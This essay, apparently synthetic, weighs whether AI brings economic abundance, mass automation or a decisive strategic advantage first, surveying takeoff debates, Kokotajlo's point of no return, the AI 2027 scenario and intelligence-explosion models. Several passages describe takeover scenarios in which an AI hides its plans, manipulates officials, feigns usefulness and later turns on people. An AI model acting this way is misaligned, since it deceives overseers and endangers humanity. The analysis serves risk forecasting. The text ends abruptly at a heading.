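# Which comes first: economic abundance, mass automation or a decisive strategic advantage from AI?

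## What would count as abundance, mass automation and decisive advantage?

Many researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring some mix of three changes. Goods and services could become so plentiful that scarcity no longer governs ordinary life, machines could take over most paid work, and one state, company or AI system could gain enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. These changes need not arrive together, and the order matters because the first will affect how the others play out. If machines take over most work while goods are still expensive, people lose their wages while they still need them. If one actor can dominate the world before the economy has changed much, that actor decides who shares in the later wealth. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more generally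 that early changes alter who holds power, what people believe about AI and which tools they have when later changes arrive. Forethought also thinks people can influence the order by speeding up some technologies ahead of others, and says hardly anyone has studied it.

### Abundance

Economists measure a country's output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services it produces in a year. High GDP per person does not necessarily bring everything people expect from abundance, such as a much shorter working week. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that humanity's struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly so. He imagined a fifteen-hour working week. US GDP per person in 2022 was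 7.3 times its 1930 level after inflation, according to Econlib's *some questions on the intriguing twentieth century*, but the working week has not fallen to fifteen hours.

Keynes himself partly explained this by separating absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of their neighbours and which may have no limit. A usable marker for abundance has to rest on absolute needs. It requires output per person several times today's, and food, housing, energy and medical care cheap enough that nearly everyone has them.

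Faster growth alone does not meet the fivefold threshold. Even at 10% a year, far above the US average of 1.8% over the twentieth century, output per person would take about 17 years to grow fivefold. A burst of invention would not be enough either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that technological progress added about 1% a year to average incomes over the past century, which multiplies them by roughly 2.7. A century of invention compressed into a decade would therefore leave incomes well short of fivefold, and the rest of the growth would have to come from another source, such as a huge workforce of robots.

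The world is also a long way from cheap essentials for all. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 847 million people, 10.4% of humanity, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, and projects 10.0% for 2026. The line for extreme poverty is $3 per person per day, and *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) associates that income with going short of food and shelter. People above that line can still be far from comfortable. Nearly half the world lives on less than $8.30 a day, according to ONE Campaign's *Poverty’s meteoric rise*, and abundance in any ordinary sense of the word would reduce that share to a few percent.

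Low production costs might not bring abundance by themselves. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another in fixed supply, such as well-placed land. Song counts the machine-made good as abundant only if total spending on it, price times quantity, shrinks towards zero. A tenfold fall in price fails this test if people respond by buying ten times as much. If spending on the good does shrink, people use some of the money they save to bid for land, so rents rise and access to good locations depends on who owned what beforehand. New building would relax the fixed-supply assumption and soften this result, but the result is still a good reason to keep housing in the marker.

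### Mass automation

Mass automation means that AI and robots actually do most of the work people were paid for, not just that they could. More than half is a natural threshold, but counting tasks isn't enough. Tractors replaced much farm labour, and the workers found other jobs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who takes this as a reason to expect the same from AI. If people keep inventing new work, machines could do more than half of today's tasks while everyone stays employed. So mass automation also requires far fewer people in paid work (or far fewer hours) and a much smaller share of income going to workers.

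The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is already falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put it at 52.9% of output for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, then revised it to 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). But the decline began long before modern AI. Figures from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, start at 65% in the early 1950s. The lab also found that the private-sector working week had barely moved from about 34 hours, which is not what we would expect to see under mass automation.

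The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on a different measure, US workers' share is already below that level. Their pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. A fall to about a quarter, alongside a steep drop in employment, would be much harder to explain without mass automation.

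Even then, the labour share can be misleading, because it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when their relative price changes by 1%. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output.

A worked example helps. Suppose production needs thinking work $T$ and physical work $P$ in equal weight, both starting at 1, and that output follows the formula economists usually use for this:

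$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \text{elasticity} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

(At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{TP}$.) As an example, suppose that AI multiplies thinking work a hundredfold while physical work stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output, as a multiple of its old level | Share of income going to physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% |
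| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in thinking only doubles output, and whoever supplies the physical work collects nearly all the income. If those suppliers are people, labour's share of income could rise even as office work is automated on a huge scale. In the bottom row, output rises enormously and physical work earns almost nothing by comparison. Much of the disagreement over AI and the economy is about which row is closest to the truth, and for how long, since robots would eventually multiply the physical work too.

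### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The definition concerns what an actor could do, so one that could take over the world but prefers not to still qualifies.

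A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve little now. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the holder may also have to be safe from any later attack. A nuclear arsenal that can ruin a rival is not enough if the rival can fire back.

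People struggle to apply the definition even to past events. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader gave the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others objected that diseases such as smallpox were responsible for much of the victory, and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. The first reader also thought the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and would have survived losing a few cities.

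The marker of a decisive advantage therefore has to be the ability to disarm every rival, including nuclear powers, with losses the holder would accept. Outsiders might not see this ability directly, and might only notice governments conceding on issues they would once have gone to war over.

Three kinds of actor could hold such an advantage:

- **A state**, or a bloc of allied states. The United States and China are the usual candidates. Forethought considers whether the leading country could simply outgrow everyone else without a fight, a route related to what some analysts call a decisive economic advantage.
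- **A company.** Forethought rates this as less likely, though still plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then, before losing it, more physical capital than the rest of the world combined.
- **An AI system** that has escaped the control of the people who built it.

These categories can overlap. Amadori and colleagues note that whoever controls a vastly superhuman system inside a state might use it to seize the state.

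### Capability, deployment and effect

For any AI ability, capability, deployment and effect come at different times, as driverless cars show. The capability arrives when a car can cross a city in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. Deployment comes when such cars make up a large part of the traffic, which takes factories, permits, insurance and willing passengers. The effect comes later still, when far fewer people drive for a living and journeys cost noticeably less. The lag is the time between capability and effect. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in some cities, but people still do most of the world's driving.

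Mass automation is a form of deployment, abundance is an effect, and decisive advantage is closest to a capability. One actor can hold a decisive advantage without waiting for millions of firms and households to adopt anything, though drones and factories also take time to build. Decisive advantage could therefore more easily come first, which is part of why the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), thinks people could lose their influence over the outcome before growth speeds up.

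The same caution applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has used the term for AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Because this definition describes what AI is able to do rather than its use, AGI in this sense might exist while nearly everyone still has a job.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Some judge its speed by economic growth instead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as roughly one in which world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Most stories of a fast takeoff depend on an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

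### The possible orders

The three events can happen in six orders. Few people defend a complete order; most have a view about which event comes first and are vague about the rest. The table pairs each order with whoever comes closest to defending it.

| Order | How it might go | Who expects something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage, automation, abundance | A state wins the AI race, then shares the benefits on its own terms | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher |
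| Decisive advantage, abundance, automation | The winner makes everyone rich while most people go on working | Hardly anyone |
| Automation, decisive advantage, abundance | People hand work and decisions to AI until they cannot take them back | Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others who warn of "gradual disempowerment", though they doubt that people would see the abundance |
| Automation, abundance, decisive advantage | Growth and mass redundancies come first, an intelligence explosion later | Forethought, as one of three illustrative paths |
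| Abundance, automation, decisive advantage | Workers with AI tools produce far more and lose their jobs only much later, if at all | Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for the first step only |
| Abundance, decisive advantage, automation | A rich country pulls away from the rest while its people still work | Hardly anyone |

The events might also happen almost together. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between, and at that speed the events could be only months apart. Or one of them might never happen. Rival powers could keep pace with each other indefinitely, new jobs could keep replacing old ones, or the wealth could stay with a few owners.

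The possibility that one of these events never happens accounts for much of the confusion in public argument. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) gains a decisive advantage and keeps the system under control. Believers in the extinction doctrine mostly agree about AI's speed and power but expect people to lose control, which gives the AI the advantage. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or nearly all human work while states and markets survive in recognisable form.

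These doctrines conflict less directly than they seem to, because they mostly concern different events. Supporters of the first two disagree about who would hold a decisive advantage. Supporters of the replacement doctrine mostly leave that event out and argue among themselves about jobs and wealth. An economist who forecasts modest growth for the next five years and a safety researcher who fears an AI takeover in the same period could both be right, if AI's economic effects lag far enough behind its capabilities.

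Amadori and colleagues admit that their sorting is rough. Their replacement doctrine includes both LeCun, who thinks AGI may be decades away, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects the price of labour to fall towards zero. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines. He hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and describes a future of cured diseases and automated work. The doctrines seem more like answers to different questions than like camps.

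Amadori and colleagues worry that this confusion will lead some governments to treat AI as a contest that nobody can risk losing while others see an ordinary commercial race, and that the misunderstanding will clear up only after relations are damaged beyond repair. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do.

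## Why might a decisive advantage arrive before the economy changes?

A decisive advantage would come first if someone's AI became powerful enough to dominate the world while the economy was still growing at roughly its usual pace. Paul Christiano thinks this is unlikely, and he answered older arguments for a fast takeoff in a 2018 essay.

Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. When he later debated the essay with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, he put world growth at 3–4% a year (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Output takes about twenty years to double at that rate, so even an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) would be hard to overlook.

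Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so before anyone builds an AI that can take over the world, somebody will build one that falls slightly short. That weaker AI would still be enormously useful, and people would use it. By the time the stronger system existed, the economy would already be growing very fast and many other actors would have AI that was almost as good. These rivals matter as much as the growth, because they could have used the earlier systems to build up their armed forces.

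### How close is the line between slow and fast?

Steady technical progress might still fail Christiano's test. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. A reply to it, evidently by Christiano, uses a simple model to show how narrow the margin is between passing and failing the test.

Suppose AI and people are perfect substitutes, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1, so the total grew from about 101 to 200 in those four years. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy would have doubled over those four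 years, before it first doubled in one, so this takeoff counts as slow.

Now suppose AI output quadruples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is 50. Over the previous four years, total output has grown by about half. Ordinary growth in human output isn't enough to turn that into a doubling, so takeoff is fast.

The reply estimated that the output of advanced AI was already growing more than threefold a year, but it gave several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model implies. People and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, new computers take time to build, and investment can't keep rising at its recent pace. Takeoff could also be faster than the model implies, because AI systems might work mostly on improving AI. That field employs few people, so progress could speed up while AI still did only a small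 share of all work. Christiano had originally put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. The reply raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on takeoffs that would only just count as fast.

A takeoff that only just counts as fast by Christiano's definition would still visibly change the economy. In the quadrupling example, output grows by a third in the last year before the first one-year doubling. Someone could therefore expect a fast takeoff and still think AI will disrupt the economy before it gives anyone control of the world. More broadly, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, the forecaster Thomas Larsen calls fast and slow takeoff unclear concepts and would like safety researchers to rely on them less.

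### Two effects with separate lags

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should watch for the point of no return rather than economic growth. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and it could come well before any takeover. It might be the day a company finishes training a dangerous system or the day it deploys one, though Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually.

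If a hostile AI gained a decisive advantage, people would have passed the point of no return. But they could also pass it without anyone gaining such an advantage, for example if AI persuasion tools damaged public reasoning so badly that governments could no longer agree on safety measures.

Kokotajlo treats faster economic growth and a point of no return as two effects of AI. Fusion power or space mining could also speed up growth in principle, but he doubts that either will do so within twenty years. Each effect of AI requires its own set of abilities and follows them after its own lag. The two effects would arrive together only if both sets of abilities appeared at about the same time and the lags were similar, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume either.

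Some invented dates show how the lags can reverse the order:

| Effect | Ability exists | Lag | Effect arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster economic growth | 2028 | 10 years | 2038 |
| Takeover | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 |

With these dates, the ability to take over arrives three years after the ability to transform the economy but takes effect six years earlier, because the lag between ability and effect is nine years longer for the economy. If firms adopted the technology in three years instead of ten, growth would take off in 2031 and the economy would change first. If adoption took four years, both would take effect at the same time.

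In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how quickly AI will be adopted once it can do 90% of knowledge jobs. He gives even odds that it will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of that point, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. He thinks AI that outperforms the greatest human experts in most fields will probably arrive within four years of the same point. So he expects superhuman AI to exist before firms have finished adopting human-level AI.

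Alexander's median for the point of no return is also ten years after human-level AI, so his forecast doesn't clearly support Kokotajlo. He thinks people would probably have a plausible chance of stopping an AI until it was either superhuman and widely deployed, or far more intelligent still and at least somewhat deployed. In his most likely scenario, people pass the point of no return at around the time growth takes off. A long economic lag means takeover comes first only if takeover doesn't depend on the same factories, permits and customers as growth does.

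### How takeover could have the shorter lag

So far, the argument shows only that the two effects need not occur together. Kokotajlo describes a range of scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth speeds up, but he accepts that it could also come years afterward.

Several of the scenarios in which a decisive advantage comes first depend on cost. New abilities tend to appear first in AI systems that are very expensive to run, and the price then falls. A firm won't replace its staff until AI is cheaper than they are, but a political faction needs only one brilliant adviser. At a million dollars a day, that adviser would cost $365 million a year, which many governments could afford. In another scenario, the first human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would then cost $20 million, so hardly any office job would be worth automating.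 But the system is good at predicting human behaviour and neutralises the people who might have stopped it.

In the second scenario, world output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, because the AI's cost and some remaining restrictions hold growth back. Christiano's definition would count this as a slow takeoff, even though people lost control before growth sped up. So even if his prediction about growth is right, we can't infer from it which event came first.

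War and politics can also move faster than industry. To speed up the whole world economy, firms would have to design and test new products, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established companies that paid for theirs long ago. Some wars end in less time than that. An AI might not even need a war if it could persuade powerful people to go on ignoring its opponents, whom Kokotajlo describes as currently a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. For example, if its safety training had failed, it could support the respected experts who already believed the training had worked.

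This is a better argument for an early point of no return than for an early decisive advantage, because even an AI that nobody opposes can't disarm a nuclear power.

Secrecy could also delay AI's effect on the economy. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research for themselves. The technology for faster growth would exist, but nobody could buy it. This seems more likely if governments run the leading projects than if companies do, since companies have investors to repay.

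Rules written to protect consumers could also slow down the economic uses of AI without doing much to slow a takeover. A company needs permission to sell a medicine or put a driverless car on the road, but an army at war needs much less permission, and an AI that ignores the law doesn't need any.

Research could also advance faster than production. Suppose a laboratory invents machines that would double the economy's growth rate, but needs five years to build enough of them. If AI keeps improving the tools of research, the laboratory may invent several more generations of technology in those five years, and one of them could be dangerous almost immediately. Kokotajlo calls this a "sonic boom". This scenario depends on AI speeding up research a great deal, and whether it will is a separate dispute.

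Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. That is true, but someone on Christiano's side could list just as many ways for growth to come first. It matters more whether takeover needs fewer physical resources and less cooperation from other people than economic growth does. The expensive adviser is a good example of a scenario that needs little of either.

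### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky goes further in Yudkowsky and Christiano, where he says he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no boom, until an AI abruptly kills everyone.

Yudkowsky argues that AI will struggle to transform the economy until it is clever enough to get around officials, and that an AI that clever would already be dangerous. Part of his case is that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He adds that governments could raise output enormously by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but choose not to. He imagines a company whose AI can drive a car perfectly well, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved its cars.

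Christiano replied that the economy also includes factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some countries might refuse to build more of these, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky's argument seems much stronger for housing and medicine than for software or data centres, and Yudkowsky himself expected AI to earn more in lightly regulated industries.

Yudkowsky also thinks AI that improves itself could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor. The chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if it leads to 1.001, so two nearly identical designs can release very different amounts of energy. He also points to chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. An AI's incentives could change just as suddenly, because it has good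 reason to wait if it can hide only 95% of its plans, but can act once it can hide all of them.

Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees fails because evolution didn't select them for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every version of AI useful. He also doubts that self-improvement will appear suddenly. If an AI can turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, then some years earlier there was probably one that could do it in a month, and that one would have become superintelligent first.

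Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that could settle this. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if clearly due to AI, would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. No such year has come yet, but both views allow for that. Christiano also predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually become good ones and speed up programming a great deal, and this has largely happened. Yudkowsky's view allows for that too, which is a weakness, because a view that allows for almost anything before a catastrophe gains little support from earlier events.

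### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo argues that Europeans conquered much of the world before economic growth took off. By 1700, according to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began in about 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850, so anyone relying on output figures for a warning would have received it about 150 years too late.

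Some of these conquests began with small forces. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a history textbook, and he took the Aztec capital two years later. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, discusses Cortés alongside Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean. He takes their conquests to show that a conqueror can start with a modest advantage and build on it, but he adds that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

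The earlier objection about smallpox applies to Cortés, since the disease killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. Smallpox doesn't explain Afonso's success, but he mostly captured trading ports, which is a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire.

The precedent has bigger problems. The European empires fought one another throughout this period, and none could have disarmed the rest. Europeans as a group gained power over many other peoples, but no single actor had a decisive advantage. The strongest states outside Europe also held out longer. China did not suffer a serious defeat by a European power until the Opium War of 1839–42, when Britain was already well into industrialisation. China was the opponent most like a modern great power, and in its case economic change came before military dominance.

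Kokotajlo mentions another reading of the history, in which computers and the internet may correspond to the ships and AI to the steam engine. In that case, large technology companies are already making the conquests, and AI will bring the growth afterwards. In a discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported the argument less than they had thought. The precedent shows that power can shift well before output does, but not how likely that is with AI.

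### Profits, jumps and quick adoption

Christiano also argues from profit. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform it, because investors would have earned enormous profits in those six months. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes people can control both systems and that no threshold lies between them. He grants that an early system might make money, perhaps as a superhuman translator, but not enough to double world output.

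His last point is more plausible than it may sound because world output is roughly $100 trillion a year. An AI industry with revenue of $300 billion would be one of the great commercial successes in history but only 0.3% of that total. As a rough guide, the reply in *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests that a slow takeoff is very likely if revenue from advanced AI reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood of a slow takeoff depends largely on how one values investors' bets on the future.

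Christiano also argues that large technical jumps are rare in fields where people already spend heavily. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, leapt ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. In his view, nobody could easily make a similar leap in an industry that had already spent trillions on research. Yudkowsky replies that breakthroughs often happen outside the areas that get the most money. The world was spending far more on other forms of transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane.

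Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, writes that someone could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but that this seems less likely. This objection weakens Kokotajlo's argument less than Yudkowsky's. With the invented dates above, takeover would still come first even if abilities improved smoothly, because the economic lag is so long.

The strongest objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that firms might adopt AI quickly. Christiano told him that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appear. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Alexander suggests that a capable AI could install itself, handle its own security and train a company's employees to use it, whereas companies that adopted computers had to hire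 technical staff and buy specialist software.

AI companies' revenue growth gives this objection some support. In most fast-growing software companies, the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, according to data in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. The same analysis found no other software company that had grown as fast as OpenAI with more than $4 billion in annual revenue. But customers can pay for AI well before they have reorganised their work enough to produce much more. Alexander knows about the revenue growth and still thinks ten years is a reasonable median for wide adoption.

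### Does a takeover need the economy?

An AI that wants to replace people depends on them to run the power stations and chip factories it needs. Kokotajlo, Larsen and the forecaster Eli Lifland addressed this problem in AI 2027, a detailed scenario they published with others in 2025. Lifland explains their thinking in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

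In the ending they thought more likely, AI systems take over the work of AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The leading system has goals of its own, but it stays at its company and makes itself useful instead of escaping. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the AI those companies still run. The company comes to rely on the system for nearly all its strategic decisions, and then the government does too.

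Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027. Over the next two years, robots build factories that make more robots, and *Introducing AI 2027* has machines doing most of the economy's work by about 2029. The AI turns on people only in 2030, once it is sure it can survive without them. Lifland admits that the team did not think very hard about the exact length of the wait. The team has since pushed back its median dates for AGI, which would delay the sequence without changing its order.

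In this scenario, mass automation therefore comes after people lose control but before the AI uses force. It is harder to say when the AI gains a decisive advantage. At the end of 2027 it can steer the people who hold power, but it probably couldn't survive a war with them. If a decisive advantage requires surviving such a war, the AI gains it only after the robots arrive. A government or company seeking to dominate the world would not have to wait for robots, because it already has people to keep the power on. It could strike before automating much of the economy if its lead in AI were large enough to disarm its rivals.

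## Can AI research be automated before most other work?

The most discussed way for a government or company to gain a decisive lead in AI is to automate AI research first. AI developers could then make faster and faster progress while most people elsewhere were still doing their jobs as usual.

AI research is a good candidate for early automation because almost all of it happens on computers, and much of it is programming, which AI already does well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Choosing what to try next seems harder to automate, though the paper cites an experiment in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems).

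The lag between capability and deployment can also be very short in AI research, because a company that builds a new model can be its first user. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used models internally that it never released. A bank, by contrast, would have to buy a model, check it and reorganise its work around it. But AI that can do research can probably do plenty of other office work too, and researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, have argued that broad automation will come first.

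### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems doing research discover a more efficient algorithm. The same chips can then run more of these AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which find the next improvement sooner. But ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers can make only once.

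The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that research effort is proportional to the level of the software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time needed changes by a factor of

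$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

The last column of the table applies if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| $r$ | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 27 years |

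Automating AI research is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Progress accelerates without new chips if $r$ is above 1, but slows down if $r$ is below 1, even though AI does all the work.

Economists reach the same condition from a standard model of growth:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of software, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains how Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI. If AI does all the research on fixed chips, $R$ is proportional to $A$, so the rate of improvement is proportional to $A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$. Growth is faster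 than exponential if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also model the wider economy, with AI as one sector among several, and allow progress in one sector to help research in another.

### How explosive could it be?

In this model, software reaches infinity at a finite date if $r$ is above 1. With $r$ at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, that date is less than two and a half years away. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and shows that software can eventually outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date, as it does if $\dot{A} = A \log A$.

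Ord's main point is about the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the loop once. If each new AI system takes three months to build and put to work, there can be only four generations in a year, however good they are. If the first doubles the level of software and the next three multiply it by 4, 8 and 16, the total gain is 1,024-fold. That is enormous, but reaching infinity would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord expects the most explosive period to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

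A thousandfold gain in a year could still put one company far ahead of the rest. Ord warns that faster progress would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

Tadepalli objects to another assumption of the standard model, that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Taken literally, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research it can do per chip on those tasks.

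An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks would raise output only about sixfold. On 90% of tasks, it would raise output about 370-fold, because all the human researchers could concentrate on the remaining tenth. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers, running on the same chips, has to cover more and more tasks.

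Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of $r$, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion to happen. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that draw on these uncertainties.

Better data on efficiency progress could change that considerably. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

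### Experiments need chips

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed to train new models and test ideas. The 49% therefore doesn't account for a common objection to the whole argument, which is that an AI might quickly come up with many promising ideas but would still need computing power (or "compute") to test them.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how much extra labour speeds up research. Under this rule, research speed is roughly labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. With a fixed number of chips, ten times as much labour makes research about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast.

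That bottleneck has a large effect on the feedback loop. With it, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by only 46%, so $r$ has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate. If $r$ were 1.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 8% longer than the last. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than this, there could even be a hard ceiling on the speed of research. At an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs equally important, unlimited labour could at most double it.

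One reply is that more efficient software can reduce the compute each experiment needs, as well as providing more researchers. If it reduced the compute needed per experiment and per researcher equally, the threshold for $r$ would go back to 1. Researchers with more time can also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, or find a smaller experiment that answers the same question. A shortage of chips has also not always been what limited research. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program.

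Compute is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year. By the same rule, this makes research about 1.6 times faster each year even if labour stays the same. But the pace then depends on chip factories and power stations, and rivals can buy chips too.

Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, though compute bottlenecks could dampen it. By late 2026 there was direct evidence of acceleration.

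### What METR found at Anthropic

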